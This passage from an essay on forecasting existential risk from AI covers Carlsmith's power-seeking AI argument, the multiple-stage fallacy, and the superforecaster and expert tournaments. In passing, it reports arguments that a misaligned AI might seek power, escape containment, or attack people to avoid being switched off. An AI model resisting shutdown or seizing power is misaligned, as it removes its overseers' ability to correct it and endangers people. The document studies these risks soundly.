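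The superforecasters' numbers show a similar contrast with Carlsmith's. They were more pessimistic than he was about the technology but much more optimistic about what would happen after it went wrong. Carlsmith gave a 21% chance that people would have the ability and the incentive to build APS systems and would find them hard to align. The superforecasters' medians for the same three steps multiply to 42%. But their medians for the remaining steps multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of the 25% that Carlsmith's numbers give.

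Part of that optimism concerns values rather than forecasts. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith considers this step largely a matter of ethics. Someone who thinks AI systems might make good use of the future could accept every prediction in the calculation and still give this step a low probability. If the superforecasters had used Carlsmith's 95%, the product of their medians would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

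That product is also well below the 1% the superforecasters gave as their overall probability. The two figures need not match, because the median for each step may come from a different person, and perhaps no superforecaster held all six. On another question, they gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply 2.4%, which may be higher because of the later deadline or the different definitions. Of these figures, only the 80% for APS systems and the 40% for AGI, both by 2070, show how much the choice of milestone can matter.

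Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. Still, he reasoned that if higher numbers from them would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him somewhat less so.

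### Does a long chain make disaster look unlikely?

The gap between 0.2% and 1% points to an old complaint about this kind of calculation, which Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy during the 2016 Republican primaries. His example was Nate Silver's six-stage estimate of Donald Trump's chances.

Yudkowsky thinks estimates made by multiplying stages can go wrong in three ways. People forget to ask how likely a later stage is given that all the earlier ones have happened. They ignore other ways of reaching the same outcome. And they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost any event look improbable. By the time he wrote, Trump had passed four of Silver's six stages. Silver's 50% for each stage implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets implied 74%. Getting that from two stages takes something like 90% for one and 80% for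 the other, and Yudkowsky points out that those numbers would have sounded very overconfident.

Soares made the same objection to Carlsmith. If someone tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step, their answers drift towards 50%, and multiplying them gives a total that drifts towards about 1.6% with six steps or 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it reflected the format more than the evidence.

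Carlsmith anticipated that the number of steps might affect the estimate. In an appendix, he merged the six steps into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent and was by then used to thinking in six steps.

The reviewers provide a better test, because several of them gave an overall figure as well as the steps. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Soares got 69% from six steps and 77% from three. Garfinkel's steps multiply to 0.4%. In a comment under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he said that this surprised him and that he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He thought the format might have pushed his answer down.

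In all these cases, as with the superforecasters, the chain gave a lower figure than the person's direct judgement or a shorter chain. That suggests the format affects the estimate, but it doesn't show which figure to believe. Direct judgements may be too high. *The multi-stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the claim that people faced with a chain of independent events fail to multiply the probabilities. Seven such steps that are each 90% likely have only a 48% chance of all happening, but a person who considers them one by one may think the outcome is very likely. Garfinkel's 2% could be the sounder figure, or it could be too high because he hadn't yet noticed how many things had to go wrong.

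A detailed chain may also make a disaster seem more likely because it reads as a story. Each added detail makes a story less probable, but people may find it more believable, as AI Impacts' respondents seem to have done when a question named a mechanism. Carlsmith has a related worry, because his argument strikes him as one very specific way for the future to go, and he thinks such visions usually turn out wrong. He adds that the friends and colleagues he talks to most about AI are far more worried about it than most people. He tried to allow for both points in his numbers, but the numbers don't show how much he took off.

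Some people deny that multiplying stages is a fallacy. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's calculation of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that doctors will one day revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he had left out alternative routes because he found them much less likely, and that he would like to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. In the same discussion, someone quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project who remembered its best forecasters using the method all the time. If so, skilled forecasters can use the method well, at least on short-run questions that let them learn from their mistakes.

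Carlsmith defends his method by arguing that some claims consist of many parts. He asks Soares to consider the claim that a person will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Anyone estimating the chance of that should multiply the probabilities of the parts. He says the skill is to divide an argument where it naturally divides. He thinks "AI will arrive", "alignment will be hard" and "we will fail to cope" are separate claims that reasonable people can doubt separately, so a three-step version can't be accused of adding needless steps. In a discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that refusing to split a claim can hide how many conditions it depends on.

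This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Soares, who agrees that some arguments are chains. He objects that Carlsmith treated disaster as the outcome that needs a chain of events, and survival as what happens if any link breaks. Soares thinks the reverse is closer to the truth. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and work on it competently. Someone who gave these conditions 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5% and the chance of disaster at 77.5%, even though none of the three estimates is especially pessimistic.

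Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether survival needs all three conditions, and that nobody should be certain it does. A competent research community might solve a hard problem, or an incompetent one might get lucky. If humanity has even a 30% chance of surviving when one or more of the conditions fail, its overall chance rises from 22.5% to 46%. Soares's chain therefore leaves out other routes to the same outcome, which is the fault he found in Carlsmith's.

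*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that listing many possible causes of a disaster, any one of which would be enough, can make the risk look too large, just as listing many necessary steps can make it look too small. Suppose a worried person lists twenty independent ways for AI to destroy humanity and gives each a 2% chance. Together they come to 33%. If the true chance of each is 0.2%, the total is only 4%, but few people can tell 2% from 0.2% by intuition.

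One commenter on the reviews suggested that people should be less nervous about very high probabilities in a chain of necessary steps than about very low ones. Giving a step 100% has the same effect as leaving it out, and nobody objects when an author leaves a step out. The commenter's example was the requirement that the universe not collapse first. Adding ten such conditions and giving each 99% out of caution would cut the total by about a tenth for no reason.

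### An attempt to "dissolve" the risk

In 2022 a health economist used Carlsmith's steps to argue that the average estimate was misleading. The economist was competing for prizes that the Future Fund, a charitable fund, had offered for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 15% if people built AGI, and would have counted a drop below 3% as a major change. The entry tried to "dissolve" AI risk with a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations.

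The economist surveyed 42 people from online communities with a strong interest in AI risk, including LessWrong. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps with two main changes. The economist asked respondents to assume that AGI would arrive, with no deadline, and added a step to exclude cases in which someone deliberately orders an AI to wipe out humanity. The economist then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by multiplying one randomly chosen respondent's answer for incentives by another's for alignment difficulty, and so on through the steps.

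Just over half of the artificial forecasts gave a risk below 3%, and about one in twenty gave 50% or more. The simple mean was 9.6%. The economist's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds, which is an average that small values pull down sharply. The economist concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk of losing control to AI is below 3%.

The forecasts bunch near zero because a high probability can't make up for a low one when they are multiplied. Four steps at 60% and a fifth at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and the total is still 1.3% if the sixth step is certain. When opinions about each step vary widely, most random combinations of them include at least one low number, which is enough to make the total small.

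Suppose, as a simpler example, that a disaster needs three steps, and each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, but we don't know which. The three probabilities may vary independently, or one unknown fact, such as how fast AI improves, may make them all 10% or all 90%.

| | Steps vary independently | Steps move together |
|---|---|---|
| Possible risks | 0.1% (1 case in 8), 0.9% (3 in 8), 8.1% (3 in 8), 72.9% (1 in 8) | 0.1% (1 case in 2), 72.9% (1 in 2) |
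| Mean risk | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds, as a probability | 3.2% | 4.9% |

When the steps are independent, half of the cases have a risk of 0.9% or less, so the economist is right that we may well live in a low-risk world. But that doesn't make the risk low for someone who doesn't know which case is real. That person should pay up to 12.5 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the disaster happens, because over many such situations it would happen one time in eight. Anyone who sold the bet for 3.2 cents each time would lose heavily.

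A commenter who worked for the foundation behind the prize made this objection, and noted that the survey's simple mean was already close to the fund's own expectations. The commenter imagined tossing a fair coin to choose between two other coins, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the chosen coin lands heads is 50%. The geometric mean of the odds also gives 50%, because the two probabilities are equally far from 50%. If one coin instead lands heads half the time and the other once in ten thousand tosses, the chance of heads is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives only 1%.

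The economist replied that there were reasonable arguments for either average, and that the important thing was to look at the whole distribution. That is sensible advice for reading the results, but an average of 1.6% would have counted as a major change for the fund, while 9.6% would not.

### When one answer predicts the next

Linking the steps also changes the bottom two rows of the table by different amounts. The mean nearly triples, but the geometric mean of the odds rises only from 3.2% to 4.9%. Someone who relied on the geometric mean could easily overlook how much linking the steps raises the mean, which is the most important fact about the example.

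The same example explains Yudkowsky's first complaint. Suppose the steps are correlated and a forecaster gives a conditional probability for each. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, the world is probably a dangerous one, so the second step has an 82% chance and the third an 89% chance. These multiply to 36.5%, which is the correct answer. A forecaster who doesn't update after imagining that the earlier steps happened will say 50% each time and get 12.5%. Conditional probabilities handle correlated steps correctly if people adjust them far enough, but Yudkowsky doubts that anyone adjusts as much for an imagined surprise as for a real one.

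Mixing answers from different respondents removes these links. Suppose one respondent gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, and the mean is 47%. If a computer mixes their answers step by step to create artificial forecasters, the mean falls to 2.6%, because nearly every artificial forecaster has at least one 10% answer.

After a commenter asked, the economist redid the calculation with each respondent's answers kept together. The mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of the odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. The economist thought an error of that size in the headline figure was tolerable when estimates ranged over several orders of magnitude. The recalculated mean of 17.3% is about eleven times the original headline figure of 1.6%. Combining different respondents' answers accounts for a factor of 1.8 in that difference,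 and the choice of average accounts for a factor of six.

Whether to keep each person's answers together depends on why they are linked. Some people may tend to be pessimistic and give high numbers for every step, in which case mixing answers from different people removes a bias. Or the steps themselves may be linked, because the same conditions that make AI hard to align also make it hard to stop. In that case, mixing discards real information. Both explanations would produce the same pattern of answers, so the survey results can't be used to distinguish them.

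Talking about the risk of the world we live in is also problematic because the survey measured how much 42 self-selected people disagreed with one another. The economist treated the range of their opinions as a range of possible worlds, each with its own true level of risk, and acknowledged that this was a weak point. If every respondent had given the same six numbers, the method would have found no uncertainty, even if they were all guessing. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith says that he generally dislikes assigning probabilities to his own probabilities and finds it clearer to ask what he would believe after thinking about the question for longer.

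One of the survey's findings doesn't depend on any of this. The fourteen respondents who described themselves as at least marginally expert differed from the rest mainly on one step. They gave about a three in four chance that humanity would fail to contain a misaligned AI that had already gained some power, while the others gave about even odds. Apart from the ethical question, this step was also where the superforecasters disagreed most with Carlsmith. The economist therefore recommended more research on containment, which is probably the most practical idea to come out of the exercise.

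### What the choice of steps leaves out

Writing the argument as a chain of steps made disagreements like that one visible, but Carlsmith's choice of steps contains assumptions that his six probabilities don't show. He made high-impact failures and disempowerment separate steps, which suggests that AI systems will first do a trillion dollars of damage and that people will then have a chance to respond. Soares doubts they will get that chance, because he thinks few systems will be capable of that much damage without also being capable of killing everyone. He also thinks people would waste a warning of that size if they got one, as he believes they did after the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith expects a vivid enough disaster to bring research bans and intense international coordination, and he cites the reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents. A reader who only enters a probability for each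 step may accept Carlsmith's picture of gradual escalation without considering any other.

The chain also leaves out the causes that link its steps. Carlsmith's candidates include a very rapid rise in AI abilities, general incompetence in how societies respond to danger, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. Any of these would raise the probabilities of several steps at once. Carlsmith thinks a good argument would make such causes steps in the chain, and he told Soares that he hoped to try this. With this approach, Silver would have asked first whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, and then how he would do at each stage.

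Carlsmith's six steps leave out some routes to disaster. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident or build one out of scientific curiosity, and a system that doesn't qualify as APS might still seek power. Carlsmith therefore calls his result a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Lifland gave 30% for the six-step scenario and 35–40% for existential catastrophe involving AI of any kind. Carlsmith's 5% is not an estimate of all AI risk, because he did not try to estimate the risk from misuse.

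People also interpret the wording of the steps differently. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and Carlsmith averaged the two sets. Soares preferred his own idea of a dangerous AI system to Carlsmith's definition and said this might explain some of their apparent disagreement. Carlsmith warned from the start that his steps were too imprecise for a prediction market.

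A later online argument about the incentives step supports his point. One person could hardly imagine a definition of "strong incentives" that the world did not already meet, and offered to bet on it, suggesting a threshold of $1 billion in spending a year. Another put the chance of strong incentives at only 90–95%, because some other kind of AI might prove more competitive by the time anyone could build a true APS system. They agreed that people would already pay more than $50 billion for such a system, but disagreed about whether that made Carlsmith's statement true.

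## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: two groups and their track record

Arguments like that one make little progress when the two sides interpret the question differently. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore spent about six months writing definitions for its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, including about three pages on what would count as an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Ezra Karger, who led the research, describes the preparation in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He hoped that people who agreed on the question and then debated it for months might come to agree on the answer, but few of them changed their minds. Participants also made many short-run forecasts, and enough of the forecast dates have now passed to test how accurate the forecasters were.

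### Who took part and what they did

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 domain experts. (Hadshar gives these two numbers the other way round, but also reports answers from 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if there were only 80.) The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats or existential risk in general. Only about 30 of them specialised in AI, so their well-known 3% estimate for AI extinction is the median of 29 answers.

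Participants first made forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the institute merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage, everyone could look at the other teams' forecasts and revise once more. All participants estimated the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. They wrote more than five million words of explanation. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the typical effort at dozens of hours, far more than a survey usually takes.

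The institute recruited its experts by writing to universities, companies and think tanks, asking its contacts to pass the invitation on, and advertising on the Effective Altruism Forum. Two analysts sorted the roughly 500 applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The tournament report, as quoted by a reader under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, acknowledges that the sample drew heavily on effective altruism. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Since many effective altruists already considered AI a threat to humanity, their presence could have raised the experts' median. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample. Nobody can say exactly which larger group they represent, whereas AI Impacts began with a defined list of published authors.

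### Rewards for forecasts that nobody can check

For questions due by 2024 or 2030, the institute set money aside for accuracy bonuses. It used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to earn the most by stating what they believe. It also gave cash prizes to participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates.

A bonus payable in 2100 offers forecasters little incentive today. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own probability on each long-run question and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say.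 The institute could check those predictions immediately and reward the best ones.

The method assumes that someone guessing a well-informed group's answer, without seeing it, will do best by working out where the evidence points. It fails if the group is badly informed. Karger's example is predicting what a random person in New York would say about a complicated subject, where the safest guess may be 50% whatever the truth is. The method has some experimental support. Karger and his colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and asked them short-run questions. One group stated its beliefs without payment, another was paid for accuracy, and the third was paid for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group.

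That experiment used the kind of questions that superforecasters have a good record on. For extinction by 2100, reciprocal scoring can only reward people for knowing what others think. Suppose an AI researcher believes the risk is 30% and expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.5%. The researcher should predict 0.5% for the superforecasters, and will earn the same reward whether or not 30% is a reasonable estimate. Hadshar lists reciprocal scoring among the tournament's advantages over ordinary surveys. But the medians of 0.38% and 3% come from what participants said they themselves believed, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants were not rewarded for the accuracy of those answers.

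The people who were best at predicting others' answers, as measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of risk. The table compares each group's median with the median of its top-scoring fifth. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

| Group | AI extinction by 2100, whole group | AI extinction, top fifth | AI catastrophe by 2100, whole group | AI catastrophe, top fifth |
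|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% | 12% | 3% |

If people who are better at predicting other forecasters' answers also tend to be better at predicting the future, the true risk is probably nearer the lower figures. This evidence is weak, partly because the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters did outscore experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been talking to for years. The two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well.

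Worried people might also score badly because most of us assume that others think more or less as we do. Someone who assumes this will predict the groups' views well if their own opinion is near the middle and badly if it is far above it, whatever AI turns out to do. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts. This error need not mean that they are also mistaken about AI.

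### Disagreement within the groups and between them

The superforecasters' and AI experts' medians differ by a factor of eight for extinction and a factor of six for catastrophe. Individual answers differ far more. In the institute's published data, six of the 88 superforecasters put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the rest, the highest answer is roughly 100 billion times the lowest. The middle 90% of all participants' nonzero answers run from about one in a million to 37%. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* includes a comment from the institute's staff showing that one superforecaster initially put the chance of AI extinction by 2030 at 21.9%. The group's median was 0.0001%.

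The two groups' estimates also overlap. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, but a quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less. It would be easy to find an expert who thought extinction less likely than a superforecaster did.

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The experts' median date for "advanced AI", which the institute defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected an AI system to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. The two groups disagreed much more about AI's effects. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2–3%.

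The superforecasters seem to have expected society to adopt even very capable AI slowly. They gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, but in a survey after the tournament they gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. That survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly.

The superforecasters' estimates also depended on whether they gave them directly or supplied parts of a calculation. Researcher Ajeya Cotra's model uses comparisons with biological brains to predict when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train "transformative" AI. With the superforecasters' forecasts of computing costs, spending and efficiency, and Cotra's assumptions for everything else, the model gives about a 35% chance by 2070. When the institute asked superforecasters directly about transformative AI, which it defined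 as AI that brings 15% growth in a year, their median was 3.75%. They may have had good reasons to reject the rest of Cotra's model, but the 3.75% alone doesn't show how much of it came from doubts about the model and its definition of success, and how much from views about computing.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the two groups' disagreement about extinction. Among people who answered the later survey, the AI experts' median estimate had been about nine times the superforecasters'. When both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, it was still six times as high.

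Much of the remaining argument was about whether AI could kill nearly everyone, and whether people would let it. Sceptics argued that the logistics would be extremely difficult, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down the millions of people who live in remote places. They also expected governments to regulate AI and people to keep it away from critical systems. More worried participants replied that an AI might attack to avoid being switched off, that it would need to succeed only once, and that people would hand over control because AI would be much more efficient. The point about remote places matters a great deal for extinction, which has a cut-off of 5,000 survivors, but hardly at all for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

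General outlook may also matter, since participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases too. They may be gloomy by temperament, or they may have concluded after reflection that civilisation is fragile. Karger says the data can't separate the two explanations. The experts don't seem to exaggerate every small probability, though. Both groups put extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a long physical record, at about 0.004%.

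The two groups also agreed more about what to do than one would expect from their probabilities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, both gave AI the largest share. Their eightfold difference in estimated risk had little effect on how they would allocate these resources, though a gap that large can matter enormously when deciding whether to halt a technology.

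### Why four months of argument changed so little

In the private first stage, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times, partly because the superforecasters had also lowered their estimate. The narrowing was statistically significant, but Karger puts little weight on this because the test treats forecasts as independent, although participants had been talking to one another and news about AI may have affected everyone.

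Dropout makes the change harder to interpret. According to a comment under the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end. The final medians still include 88 of the 89 superforecasters, which suggests that the institute kept the last forecasts of people who left. Those people could not respond to later arguments, so the medians may understate how much the debate persuaded those who stayed. Karger agrees that this is a serious problem for measuring persuasion, but he thinks most of the people who left would not have changed their forecasts much if they had stayed.

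The quality of the debate varied. Karger read the exchanges as they happened and recalls experts who based their forecasts on *The Precipice*, a book in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% within about a century. Superforecasters replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the conversation got no further. In other exchanges, one person pointed out a fact the other had forgotten, and the other changed their forecast.

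Several participants blamed the format. One commented on the announcement that a first forecast about pandemics had taken 90 minutes, and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive. By then they had forgotten their reasoning. Most of their dozen teammates had anonymous usernames. Another participant kept wishing for a video call to examine people's assumptions.

Karger and colleagues offer a less forgiving explanation, which is that participants looked for evidence that they were already right. Ideally rational people would move closer together after sharing evidence for four months, but people seeking confirmation would not, especially on questions where they will never be shown the correct answer. The researchers note that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That pattern fits their explanation, but it also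 fits a sincere belief that AI will be fairly harmless until it becomes very powerful. We can't tell from the tournament how much of the failure to converge was due to the people and how much to the comment threads. The institute later ran a smaller, more closely guided debate to find out.

### Thirty-eight questions with answers

The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares them with the outcomes of 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. In its summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute counts 172 questions in all, so more than three-quarters were still open at that point.

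Four of the settled questions were about AI's scores on difficult tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
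| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress surprised both groups, and it surprised the superforecasters more. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so someone who underestimated that would get all of them wrong at once. It is therefore safer to treat them as something closer to a single surprise, which on average the experts had considered about two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters had. If the results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities each group gave them. The experts' forecasts would then make the whole set of outcomes about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' forecasts did, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

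Climate technology changed slowly, and the experts' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters' because they expected faster change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024; the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in AI too, and their forecasts there were more accurate because change was fast.

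Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

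However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but there was no sign that it beat extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

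The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the risks, including AI, so the tournament isn't evidence that the more accurate forecasters were either more or less worried than the others. Good and bad forecasters may still differ in their views about extinction. The tournament measured skill roughly, using 38 questions, including several whose outcomes were correlated, and this makes any real correlation between skill and beliefs look smaller.

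### What the record can support

People who prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% usually cite their record. In this tournament, these generalists matched the specialists on the specialists' own subjects, which is impressive and a good reason to take them seriously, but not a reason to prefer their estimate. Their earlier successes were on questions that resolved within about two years, and AI was among the subjects they got most wrong here. The no-change rule matched or beat most of the participants, yet nobody would use it to estimate the risk of something that has never happened, so we should also be careful about relying on track records for such estimates.

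Skilled forecasters do not all give low numbers either. In the comments on the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a reader cites estimates from 13 members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group. They put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. A takeover need not kill anyone, so this figure is not directly comparable with the tournament's. Another reader noted that Samotsvety had stood out in public forecasting contests and gave higher estimates of AI risk than most superforecasters, but admitted that this was a handful of cases, noticed by someone who already shared the group's concern. Even so, these cases show that relying on forecasters with good track records does not produce a single estimate.

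The benchmark results are a good reason to revise the superforecasters' estimate upwards, but they can't close the gap with the experts' estimate. The experts came closer on AI progress, which is the case for trusting their 3%, but they still gave the olympiad result only an 8.6% chance, and the climate questions suggest that specialists may simply expect their own fields to move quickly. More importantly, a person can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill us. If the superforecasters' only mistake was to expect AGI too late, correcting it would bring them to about 1%, the figure they gave when they assumed AGI by 2070. That is still a sixth of the experts' answer on the same assumption.

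Recruitment probably affected both groups' estimates, which is another reason for caution. The experts came partly from communities that already worried about AI, which may have raised their median. But Karger suggests that some of the most alarmed experts stayed away because they would rather reduce the risks than spend 50 hours estimating them, which would have lowered it. At least three superforecasters declined to take part because they considered the risks negligible, so those who joined may have been more worried than other superforecasters. The much larger AI Impacts survey of published AI researchers gives some support to the experts' 3% median. Its median was not far off, at 5% for a broader outcome with no deadline, but it also relied on people who chose to reply.

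Choosing a number between the two medians would be no safer, because the truth may lie outside that range. Both groups might, for example, have trouble with tiny probabilities, as the institute found the public did when it asked them for odds. Clancy, who was studying whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, ran his analysis separately with each group's forecasts and got very different results. Karger recommends this approach. A conclusion that holds at both 0.38% and 3% doesn't depend on which group is right, but if the conclusion changes, its author should be uncertain. Someone who thinks both groups are badly wrong would have to try other numbers too.

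More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have considered the outcome nine times as likely as the superforecasters did, but if he hasn't, the superforecasters will have considered it only about 1.09 times as likely as the experts did, which is hardly evidence in their favor. Most of the other questions are likely to be less informative. When the institute compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, it found few short-run questions on which their median forecasts differed much, so the results in 2030 will probably be close to what both sides expected.

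## Eight weeks of debate between people at 0.1% and people at 25%

The researchers who ran the tournament had chosen its short-run questions themselves. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked people who disagreed about AI to look for the questions that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

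Of the study's 22 participants, 11 were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts). All of them had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had stood out for their reasoning. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected each of them to give an estimate above 10%. It began recruiting them from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study.

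Some critics of the tournament had suspected that the superforecasters never heard the best arguments for AI risk. This time the institute gave the sceptics a reading list and arranged question sessions with specialists, including some from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. It also moderated about 35 hour-long video calls between people on opposite sides. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

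Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes permanent rule by AI systems if enough people survive. One participant went from 65% to 55% partly because AI might take over without killing everyone, which would not have been a reason to lower the estimate under the usual definition.

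### How far anyone moved

| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose and their mean fell, so the direction of their small change depends on which average is used. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the debate was not the only cause. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, politicians and the public were starting to pay attention, and three of the six said they lowered their estimates because of that reaction.

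Small shifts in belief are common in this kind of study. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed said such a project had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. In a final survey, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and its version of the other side's case mostly matched the other side's own. The groups also disagreed about more than whether a few people in remote places would survive. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. That ratio is much smaller than the one for existential catastrophe, but the disagreement is still very large.

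### Measuring a crux

The participants and the institute came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated the chance of the event and the chance of an AI catastrophe if it happened. The institute then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen. It could do this because a participant's current estimate of catastrophe has to equal the average of the estimates with and without the event, weighted by how likely each case is.

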